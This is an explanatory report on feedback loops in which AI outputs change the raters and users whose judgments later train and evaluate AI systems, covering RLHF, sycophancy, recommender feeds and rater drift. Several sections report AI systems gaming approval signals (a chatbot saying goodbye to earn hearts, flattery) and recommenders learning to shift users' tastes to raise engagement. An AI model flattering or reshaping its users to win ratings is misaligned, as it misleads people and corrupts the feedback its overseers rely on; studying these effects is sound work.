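# Feedback loops in which AI outputs reshape the human judgments later used to evaluate the AI

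## The loop between an AI system and the people who rate it

AI developers use human judgement to decide what counts as a good output. People compare two answers from a chatbot, press a thumbs-up button, or click on one recommended video and not another, and developers use these reactions to train the system, test it and choose which version to release. Anyone who gives these judgements is a rater, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user. Raters also read what the system produces, often every day, and this can change what they believe, want and approve of. If their changed judgements then shape later outputs, the system and its raters form a closed loop. The worry is that measured approval could rise while quality stays the same or falls.

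### From one rating to the next model

Ratings usually shape a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards outputs that people rate highly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to fit a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an output. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

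Suppose a rater sees answers A and B and picks A. The reward model gives each answer a score, s, and a standard formula turns the difference between the scores into a predicted chance that people prefer A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If the two scores are equal, the reward model predicts an even split, and if s_A is one point higher, it predicts that about 73% of raters choose A. Because this rater chose A, training raises s_A relative to s_B. After training on many thousands of such choices, the reward model can score answers that no person has read.

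*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a language model using the hearts that users of its chatbot could leave on messages. Users left one on about one message in a thousand. The team gathered a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability that an answer would get one. They then trained the language model on three scores at once (helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts) and ran an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.72%. Users tended to leave hearts at the end of a conversation, so saying goodbye had become an easy way to get one. The same version's helpfulness score fell by 16%.

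Developers use ratings a second time when they choose between finished versions, a step known as outer-loop selection. Across ten earlier models, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the reward model's average score and the change in hearts from live users, and they recommend the score as one check before a release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also describes using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data both as a training signal and in A/B tests before launch. It discusses a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew for flattering users.

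RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. Lambert places it alongside instruction training and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Human approval has the most influence in areas without such checks, such as tone, advice, opinion and companionship.

### Goodhart's law and the proxy gap

A heart or a thumbs-up is a proxy, a signal that developers can measure and optimise. It is meant to stand for their target, such as accuracy or the user's considered interest. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how optimising the proxy typically improves the target at first, until the correlation between them breaks down and further optimisation makes the target worse.

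*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from Meta's social chat characters. The reward model fitted to user traffic scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for successful versions. But in the live test, engagement depth (roughly, how much active users used the product) fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. Engagement is itself only a proxy for anything users would call good, so the case shows that two proxies diverged, but not whether users would have judged version 12 to be worse.

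Some notation helps from here on. Let r(x; θ) be the rating that a rater in state θ gives to output x. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use θ for a person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects their evaluation, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Let v(x) be the value of the same output by a fixed standard; how to choose that standard is a hard question in its own right. The proxy gap for a model M is then

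G(M, θ) = the average of r(x; θ) − v(x) over the outputs x that M gives.

A positive gap means that ratings flatter the model, and a negative one that they undersell it. Now let a new model M₁ replace M₀ while the raters move from θ₀ to θ₁. The change in the gap splits into two parts:

G(M₁, θ₁) − G(M₀, θ₀) = [G(M₁, θ₀) − G(M₀, θ₀)] + [G(M₁, θ₁) − G(M₁, θ₀)]

In the first bracket, the outputs change while the raters stay fixed. This is ordinary proxy gaming, as in the goodbyes example. The second bracket holds the outputs fixed and captures the change in the raters. The part of that change caused by exposure to AI outputs is rater drift.

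Suppose a chatbot gives plain answers worth 6 out of 10 and flattering answers worth 4. Early raters score the plain answers 6 and the flattering ones 7. After some months of use, they still score the plain answers 6 but now score the flattering ones 8. The chatbot's old model flatters in 20% of its answers and its new model in 50%.

| Model | Raters | Average rating | Average value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
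| Old | Early | 6.2 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| New | Early | 6.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Old | Late | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| New | Late | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The developer sees ratings climb from 6.2 to 7.0 while value drops from 5.6 to 5.0. The gap between them grows by 1.4 points, of which proxy gaming accounts for 0.9 and drift for 0.5. Those shares depend on the order of the calculation. If the raters change first, under the old model, drift contributes only 0.2 and the change of model contributes 1.2. The 0.3-point difference is an interaction, because a new taste for flattery adds more to the gap when the model flatters more.

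The fixed standard v drops out of the second bracket because the outputs there are the same before and after. A developer can therefore measure a change in raters by having the same people rate the same outputs twice, without having to define quality.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea, then to do so again after a median of 23 days. The human-written idea was the same both times. Between the two rounds, the team tuned its idea-selection system to the first set of ratings. The tuned system's picks seemed to score better, but the gain disappeared once the team corrected for changes in each person's rating of the unchanged idea. That rating rose by an average of 0.44 points out of 10, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the shift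 was not statistically significant. The design also does not show that AI ideas caused the shift, since the researchers may have grown used to the rating form or read something in the meantime. The study is better evidence that changes in raters' judgments can make a system appear to improve than that exposure to AI changed those judgments. Lambert writes that human preferences "constantly drift", but lists the effect of repeated labelling on a rater's own preferences as an open question.

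Unless annotators rate the same answers more than once, it is hard to tell whether the answers or the annotators' judgments have changed. One of Nie and colleagues' reward models agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from its own period, but on only about 57% of those from the next three months. By then, new model versions were producing new kinds of answers, and the annotators' judgments could have changed as well. Having the annotators judge the old answers again would separate these two effects.

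Average ratings can also change because different people are giving them. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) draw on an experiment in which people's political identity predicted which chatbot they chose. They then trained pairs of identical language models on simulated feedback, one from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican one. The two models in a pair then chose different answers on 12 to 41% of unseen survey questions with large partisan gaps, although no simulated rater had changed an opinion. A change in who uses a chatbot would move its ratings in much the same way as a change in its users' opinions, which is another reason to go back to the same people.

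### Fooling, pleasing and changing a rater

An output can earn more than it deserves in three ways, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

Fooling a rater means giving them a false picture of the output. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) cites a well-known example from early work on human feedback, in which a robot hand learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The raters' standards were sound, but they had a poor view of the scene and would have rated it lower from another angle.

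An AI system pleases a rater when it earns approval for something other than the quality being rated. The rater may see the output accurately but like being agreed with. Sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery beyond what the facts or the user's interest warrant, works largely this way. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) collects findings on both pleasing and fooling raters. People prefer responses that agree with them, which is pleasing, and they judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are, which is fooling.

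Changing a rater means changing θ itself. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about health works better than holding her to the plan. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely content. She is not mistaken about what the assistant did, and learning more about its answers need not lower her rating. The change in her judgement can be detected only by comparing it with her earlier judgement or with that of someone who never used the assistant.

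Fooling and pleasing raters both push r(x; θ) above v(x) without changing θ, so they are forms of proxy gaming. They can turn into the third kind, because a user who believes a confident error will use that belief to judge answers in the next conversation.

But a changed judgement may also be a better one. Suppose raters give 4 to a correct but unfamiliar answer that deserves 7, then raise their rating to 7 after the chatbot explains it well. Their ratings have drifted up by three points, and the gap between the rating and the deserved score has closed from −3 to zero. Downward drift can also be an improvement, as when people who have met a few invented references start marking down answers they would once have praised. Freezing the raters' early preferences is not a safe alternative. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot optimised for what its user, Charlie, endorsed at the outset.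 If Charlie began by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot would keep encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them later. The size of the drift therefore shows how far judgement has moved, but separate evidence is needed to tell whether it moved towards the truth or away from it.

### Three timescales

The loop can operate on three timescales. Within one session, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) do not change, but the conversation accumulates, and each answer can affect how the user interprets the next. Over weeks of use, people form habits, expectations and beliefs that they bring to every new session. Over successive training rounds, developers collect new ratings and use them to build a new model. Nie and colleagues went through 15 versions, starting in January 2024 and deploying the last in April 2025. OpenAI released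 five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

The tests used to choose between versions do not match these speeds well. Nie and colleagues ran each A/B test for seven days, long enough to detect effects within sessions but too short for much of what builds up over weeks. Users in both arms also start with the same history. If a year of chatbot use has made all of them fonder of flattery, comparing the arms will not reveal that change, even though it will help decide which arm wins.

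Developers have good reason to train on recent data. Nie and colleagues trained one copy of a model on conversations from the latest version and another on conversations from older versions, and the first produced 10.6% more engagement depth. The most recent conversations also come from the people with the longest exposure to earlier versions, so training on them strengthens the feedback loop.

### Whether the loop needs intent

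Agent-level intent would mean that the model represents a change in the user as a goal and gives certain answers to bring it about. The change could instead be a by-product. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) calls the mismatch in recommender systems "functional, not intended": the systems work as designed, their outputs influence what users do, and that behaviour becomes the next training data. The same could happen with a chatbot, even if the model represents nothing about the user's tastes. If flattering answers make people fonder of flattery, the next batch of ratings will favour it more strongly, the next reward model will learn that preference, and the next chatbot will flatter more.

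An objective can reward influence that nobody asked for. Carroll and colleagues give a toy example in which a system may show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes the first one, so the system loses 100 points, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each later one at plus 100. Over any run of more than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to show him conspiracy theories every time. A system could find that policy by trial and error, without planning to influence Bob. The example shows mathematically what the objective rewards, but not how often real training finds such policies.

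The example also depends on adding up rewards over a long interaction, which much chatbot training does not do. Nie and colleagues, for instance, hold the conversation so far fixed and optimise only the final response, so an answer gets no credit for making the user easier to please next week. Such training can still reward influence on users indirectly, because the ratings for the next version come partly from people who have spent months using the last one.

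## How recommendation feeds change what users want

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products a platform shows each user. They created this kind of feedback loop at scale long before chatbots did, and researchers have tested them on thousands of real people. The raters are ordinary users, and the proxy for their judgment is usually a click, a like or time spent on the site.

### From a click to the next feed

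In each cycle, a model uses the record of a person's past behaviour to predict how likely she is to click on each available item. The platform ranks the items by these predictions and shows her the top ones. Seeing those items and not others may change her interests. The platform then adds her new clicks to the record and retrains the model on them.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes preference and behaviour as causes of each other, because people click on what they like but can also come to like what they have clicked on. It defines a preference as any mental process, conscious or not, that makes a person like or dislike something. A recommender cannot observe that process directly, so it has to infer it from behaviour.

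A simple rule for the third step makes the new preference a weighted average of the old preference and what the feed showed:

p_(t+1) = (1 − a) · p_t + a · x_t

Suppose a feed contains only politics and sport. In round t, a user, Dana, clicks on a political item she sees with probability p_t and on a sports item with probability 1 − p_t. The share of political items in her feed is x_t, and a, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much one round changes her taste. If x_t equals p_t, her taste stays the same. But a system built to maximize clicks has a reason to give the topic she is more likely to click a larger share than that.

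Suppose the feed gives 90% of its slots to whichever topic Dana currently prefers. She starts with a 60% chance of clicking on politics, and a = 0.2.

| Round | Chance of clicking a political item | Political share of feed | Share of all items clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% | 58% |
| 2 | 66% | 90% | 63% |
| 3 | 71% | 90% | 67% |
| 4 | 75% | 90% | 70% |
| 5 | 78% | 90% | 72% |
| Long run | 90% | 90% | 82% |

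The feed is the same in every round, so the whole rise in clicks comes from the change in Dana. A platform that watched only its click rate would see the recommender as steadily improving. Yet in each round the system just favours the topic she already prefers, without any planning. Small initial differences can also become large. Under the same rule, a user who begins at 51% ends up at 90%, and one who begins at 49% ends up at 10%.

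Clicks can give a false picture of users' tastes even if those tastes never change. In the first round, 93% of Dana's clicks land on politics, because politics fills most of her feed. A model that counted her clicks without accounting for what she was shown would greatly overestimate her interest in politics. For the same reason, a researcher cannot infer a change in taste from clicks alone.

The rule makes two assumptions that may be wrong. The first is that exposure increases liking, but people also get bored with what they see or react against it. The second is that every change is reversible, so if Dana's feed went back to half politics and half sport, her taste would drift back towards 50%.

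### Why a system that plans ahead can gain by changing its users

The recommender in Dana's example optimises only for the next click. Some systems instead maximise engagement over a long series of recommendations, usually with reinforcement learning. Unlike a one-step objective, this rewards the system for changing users in ways that increase later engagement.

Suppose a user clicks on half of the cookery videos he sees and a fifth of the celebrity gossip videos, but each gossip video he sees raises his chance of clicking on the next one by ten percentage points, up to 90%. A system that maximizes the chance of a click on the next video shows him cookery. Over ten videos, though, showing only cookery gets an average of 5 clicks, while showing only gossip gets 6.2. The two strategies tie at seven videos. Over a longer run, a system that plans ahead gets more clicks in total by showing gossip,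 even though it gets fewer at first.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons why some tastes can produce more engagement than others. A platform may have more content for them, or they may be stronger tastes. The paper's simulation uses another reason, which is that users with some tastes are more predictable. It represents possible tastes as points on a circle and starts a group of users at one point. Users whose tastes lie in certain other regions choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The simulated users adjust their tastes towards whatever they expect the feed to offer, a rule borrowed from an economic model of chosen preferences.

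The team compared a one-step recommender with one trained to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. They scored each system's recommendations against three sets of tastes: those users had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
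| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system earned 31% more engagement than the one-step system, but its recommendations were worth almost nothing when judged by users' initial tastes. The one-step system also shifted tastes in the same direction, though less, despite its short planning horizon. The penalty worked well by the two alternative standards. Carroll and colleagues call the lost engagement slight, but it was about 30% of what the unpenalised system earned, which few platforms would consider slight. Which of the three standards should count is a separate question, because people don't always endorse the tastes they started with.

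*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a formal definition of user tampering. It compares two systems trained in the same way, one in the real world and one in a world where recommendations have no effect on what people want. If the two systems would recommend different things in any situation, the real-world one is exploiting user tampering. Because the test compares behaviour, it can find tampering in a system that has no concept of a user's mind.

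In one simulation, a recommender chose 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run reward of each choice. A strongly left-wing user started out clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each article from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a click rate of 75%.

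For roughly the first quarter of a session with left-wing users, the system showed centrist and left-wing articles to infer their politics. It then switched mainly to right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they clicked on, having become more partisan. It used the same strategy with right-wing users, with left and right reversed. It could not shift centrists' tastes, so it showed them what they already liked.

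A much cruder policy earned similar rewards by recommending the first ten articles at random and then staying with whichever source had done best. Training still repeatedly converged on tampering, so the side effect on users was large compared with what the system gained from it. In that environment, at least, a designer could have avoided most of the tampering with little loss of reward.

Carroll and colleagues' simulated users move towards what they expect to see, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulated partisans move away from it. In each simulation, a learning system found a way to exploit the reaction, which suggests that the incentive does not depend on one theory of how tastes change. It does require that tastes change in some way, and both teams built that into their simulations. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a system optimizing for the long run would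 act on its incentive, and that real settings may not share this property. Earlier simulations had found related shifts under population-based training, which repeatedly copies the better-scoring of several models. None of this work measures how often deployed systems exploit changes in users' tastes, although YouTube and Meta have published research on reinforcement learning for recommendations.

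### What happened when researchers changed real feeds

Experiments on live platforms test a narrower question, whether exposure to a feed changes the user. In the largest, academics working with Meta altered the feeds of consenting users for about three months around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) kept the ranked feeds of their 23,377 Facebook users but moved down all content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups.

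Two later teams studied X without the company's help. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign to install a browser extension that reordered their feeds. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days of normal use, the extension moved such posts down for some participants and added them for others over the course of a week, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

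*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) studied X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some participants had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment and others the chronological one, so the team could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

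| Change to the feed | What people saw | What they did | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram: chronological order | On Facebook, 15.2% more political content and 68.8% more from untrustworthy sources | Spent much less time on the platforms | No detectable change |
| Facebook: less from like-minded sources | 36.2% of content from such sources, against 53.7% in the control group | Engaged less with such content in total, but more often per item seen | No measurable change on eight measures |
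| X: hostile posts moved down | 91.2% less exposure to them | No significant change in visits, likes or reposts | 2.11 degrees warmer to the other party, on a scale of 0 to 100 |
| X: hostile posts added | 23.1% more exposure to them | No significant change in visits, likes or reposts | 2.48 degrees colder |
| X: algorithm switched on | More conservative and activist posts, fewer from news outlets | Used X more and followed more conservative activists | More conservative views on policy and current events; no change in partisanship or hostility between parties |
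| X: algorithm switched off | More posts from news outlets | No significant change | No significant change |

All of these interventions changed what people saw, often by a lot. They changed behaviour less consistently, and most of the null results concern attitudes. *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with Andy Guess, reports another null result from the Meta project, where showing people fewer reshared posts did not shift their political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues also cite studies of YouTube and Google's search engine that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which an algorithm shows people more and more of what they already agree with.

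The contrast between the Meta results and the reranking experiment on X is probably partly due to what each team changed. Nyhan and colleagues reduced content from whole categories of source, and political content made up only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts they thought most likely to cause hostility, and recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. The platforms and election years also differed, so nobody can say how much of the contrast comes from the content.

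Two degrees out of a hundred is a small change, and both confidence intervals come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 for the warming, −4.79 to −0.17 for the cooling). Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the change is still meaningful because it matches roughly three years of the long-term trend in American partisan feeling. The team took its final measurement the day after the experiment ended, so the study doesn't show how long the change lasts. Participants felt angrier and sadder while looking at a feed with more hostile posts, but these emotional effects had gone by the final survey.

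That experiment's most informative result for the feedback loop may be that visits, likes and reposts barely changed, even though feelings towards the other party moved in both directions. A platform that judged the two feeds by those measures would have had little reason to prefer either, and no sign that they were affecting people differently. Political posts did get more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Both findings count against the simplest explanation of how feeds spread hostility, which is that angry posts spread because they earn more clicks.

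These experiments give more evidence about what users think than about what they want. A survey can show that someone likes Republicans less without showing whether she now wants more posts attacking them. None of the four teams measured rater drift directly, by comparing how often people clicked on the same posts before and after the feed changed. Nyhan and colleagues found that people engaged with like-minded items at a higher rate once they saw fewer of them, but that looks more like an effect of scarcity on an existing taste than a new taste. The best evidence of a lasting change in what users want is the accounts that Gauthier and colleagues' participants chose to follow.

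### What a null result over weeks can rule out

The averaging rule shows why a short experiment could miss a slow effect. Suppose that each week a feed moves a person's taste 1% of the remaining distance toward what it shows. After twelve weeks her taste has moved 11% of the way, which a survey might well miss. After two years it has moved 65% of the way.

The groups compared in the Meta studies share a history, which is also a problem in A/B tests of chatbots. Most people in the studies had presumably used ranked feeds for years, and if those feeds had already changed them, a few months of a different feed might not change them back.

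Gauthier and colleagues tested this second explanation. If the algorithm changes people's views early and the change persists, switching it on for people who have been using a chronological feed should change their views, and switching it off for the others should have little effect. The results fit this prediction. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.21. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers ordinarily spread.) Switching it off moved people an estimated 0.02 in the same direction, whereas a full reversal would have been about −0.12.

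The accounts participants followed offer a possible mechanism. People who got the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists, and people who left it kept following the accounts they had already added. In the simple rule for Dana, her taste fades once the feed changes. The rule leaves out the accounts she follows, which stay on her list until someone removes them.

The result is not conclusive. Only about 1,200 participants had been on the chronological feed at the start, and they had chosen it over the default, so they may react differently to a new feed than other users do. The team reweighted the two groups to match on age, education and similar characteristics and still found the asymmetry, but reweighting cannot correct for unrecorded traits. The shift also appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, and the study covered only one platform during one summer.

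The claim that feeds change people slowly is harder to test. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on which party people identified with, and a summary from the University of St.Gallen, where one of them works, suggests that such identities may take much longer than several weeks to shift. That could be true, but the same explanation could be given for a null result after three months or a year, and if a study began with long-standing users, someone could always say it started too late. Anyone who accepts every positive result and explains away every null one this way is making a claim that no evidence could count against.

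A claim that feeds change attitudes slowly can be tested if it specifies a rate and a deadline beforehand. Nyhan and colleagues removed about a third of the like-minded content from users' feeds and, after about three months, could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. If this intervention changed attitudes at a steady pace, the change must therefore have been slower than roughly half a standard deviation a year. Slower or delayed change remains possible, but anyone who expects it can predict how large it should be by a given date. This bound is loose, because half a standard deviation a year would transform a country's politics quite quickly, and it doesn't apply to abolishing the feed altogether.

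Even a long trial of this type would miss some effects, because each experiment changed the feeds of only a tiny share of a platform's users. The participants' friends, and the politicians and activists they followed, kept writing for an audience that the usual algorithm had selected. If ranking changes people mostly by changing what others post, comparing individual users will not detect this effect.

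### Whether changed tastes reached the next round of training

None of these field experiments examined how changes in users affected the recommender's later training. The platforms presumably kept collecting the participants' clicks, but the researchers did not study what any model learned from them or how that changed its recommendations to other users. The simulations do model the full loop, since their recommenders learn from the responses of users they have already changed, but those users are simple programs rather than people.

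Gauthier and colleagues came closest to showing this effect in real people. They compared the chronological feeds of participants who had spent the experiment on the algorithmic setting with those of participants who had stayed on the chronological one. A chronological feed contains only posts from followed accounts, so any difference had to come from whom people had chosen to follow. Posts from conservative accounts took up 9 percentage points more of the feed among participants who had been exposed to the algorithm, an increase of 60%. The data came from the minority of participants who installed a browser extension, so the exact figure warrants some caution. Still, the study shows an algorithm's output changing people's choices, and those choices changing what they see next, without any retraining of the model.

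A recommender can create such a loop separately for each user, because it fits each feed to one person. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that today's language models mostly learn from all their users together. If a chatbot changes some people's judgement, their altered ratings can shape the answers everyone else gets, including new users.

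## How AI outputs change the judgements of raters

An AI system's answer can sway people while they are looking at it without changing how they judge things on their own. To tell whether people's own judgements have changed, researchers have to record them before showing people the AI's. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments that did this with 1,401 participants.

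### From biased labels to biased people

In the main experiment, people saw twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but the first fifty participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time, a slight bias. The researchers then trained a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier, on those 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new groups as more sad.

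The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. Participants were right only 63% of the time, so the faces didn't reliably predict which label a group would get. A classifier with little useful information predicts best by choosing the more common label, even if it is only slightly more common. Glickman and Sharot checked this explanation with artificial labels that had the same three-point bias. The network's bias stayed at three points when the labels were otherwise correct, but it classified every group as more sad when they were otherwise random.

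A new set of fifty people first did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In each of 300 further trials, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that trial, were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and this share rose steadily over the trials, so they had learned the network's bias and were not just copying its answers.

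In other versions, the partner's answers came from people who had studied the first participants' answers and then judged new groups. The researchers also misled some participants about who or what their partner was.

| Source of the partner's answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in first 50 trials | "More sad" in last 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Network | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
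| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | Another person | 51.5% on average | No significant trend |

Both the network's stronger bias and the belief that it was an AI influenced participants. When their partner disagreed with them, participants switched to the partner's answer 33% of the time if they knew the partner was an AI, and 11% of the time if they knew it was a person.

In the experiment, a model trained on biased labels made other people's labels more biased, which is most of one cycle of the feedback loop. The researchers did not train a second model on the new labels, so the results don't show whether the bias would have kept growing.

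Participants also had fairly good reason to learn from the network, because they had half a second to look and the researchers had told them that the algorithm was trained for the task. The same willingness to learn helps when the AI is right. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Thirty trials with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points pushed their own estimates up by about 2 points. Thirty trials with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two effects were equally large on a common scale, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, so raters' own reports are a poor measure of how much an AI has affected them.

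A further test used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, which produced white men 85% of the time when asked for photos of financial managers. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people, who differed in race and gender, was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38% afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no significant change. Some participants may have taken the images as a hint about the expected answer, but brief looks at the images were enough to shift their choices.

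### Opinions picked up while writing

Raters often judge text on questions that have no correct answer, unlike questions about faces and dots. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that the researchers had set up to argue for one side.

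In a survey after the writing task, 45% of people whose assistant favoured social media said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The assistant that criticised social media moved opinion by a similar amount in the other direction, and both effects were about 0.2 standard deviations. Few people noticed the slant, and even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

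Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions before they wrote, because people may cling to a view they have just stated. Since participants were randomly assigned, the difference between groups is still good evidence of an effect, but it can't show how much any one person's opinion changed. At the end, the team asked participants what they had believed before writing, and found that the assistants had shifted those recollections too, by 0.14 standard deviations. A rater who checks whether an AI has changed her mind may therefore be comparing her present view with a memory that has shifted in the same direction.

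*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, again found that attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. This time the team surveyed people before the task as well as after it. Biased suggestions had more effect than ready-made arguments for the same position, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, which attributes this to people writing the biased views themselves. This fits the earlier study, where participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. If the assistant's arguments had been persuading them, the lean should have grown as they wrote.

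Naaman told Scientific American that the team had warned people about the bias both before and after they wrote, but the participants' attitudes still shifted.

In both studies, the researchers deliberately made the assistant one-sided, so the results show what a slanted model can do but not how slanted ordinary models are. The surveys also measured opinions about the topic, not ratings of AI answers. Someone who has come to view social media more favorably would probably give a higher score to an answer that praises it, but neither study tested this.

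### How firmly raters hold their preferences

People paid to compare chatbot answers often have no prior opinion about them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well these raters retain the preferences they form. The method comes from research on choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps what a person chose and checks whether they object.

Fifty online workers each compared twenty pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked an answer linking Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

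Only some of the missed swaps were clear cases of people arguing for an answer they had rejected. In 21% of all the swaps, people defended the substituted answer using its actual content. In another 34.5%, their reasons matched the answer they had originally picked, as if they had not read the new one closely, and 35.5% of the justifications were too vague to classify. The 91% figure is also not an error rate for real training data, because annotation platforms do not normally swap people's choices. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swaps changed people's later choices between faces and their voting intentions, but did not test whether the annotators' later ratings changed.

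Wu also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model by flipping some of the labels in a public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons. Flipping 16% of the labels halved a small model's typical score difference between preferred and rejected answers, while a larger model's halved at 33%. But the standard check, how often the model ranks a pair of answers correctly, barely showed the problem. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

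Under the rating formula from the start of the report, random label errors can shrink the difference between two answers' scores without changing their order. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. The reward model fits a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If random errors flip 20% of the labels, A's share becomes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%, and the score difference falls to 0.24. The model still ranks A first, so its accuracy on this pair stays the same.

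Rater drift can do more damage than random error because it shifts judgments in the same direction. Suppose that exposure to AI outputs leads a fifth of the people who preferred A to switch to B, and nobody switches the other way. A's share falls from 60% to 48%, and the reward model ranks B first, even though only 12% of the labels have changed, compared with 20% in the random case. Collecting more ratings from the same people would not fix this, because the extra ratings would lean the same way.

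Errors also matter more when the two responses have similar scores. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, both reward models lost nearly all of their signal, but flipping the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. Raters are presumably also easiest to influence when the scores are close.

In a last test, each reward model picked the best of up to 64 answers to a question. Flipping half the labels at random leaves no information in them, and the model trained on these labels picked answers that were no better than chance when scored by a reward model trained on the original labels. The scores it gave its own picks still rose as it had more answers to choose from, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to be larger than the highest of 8.

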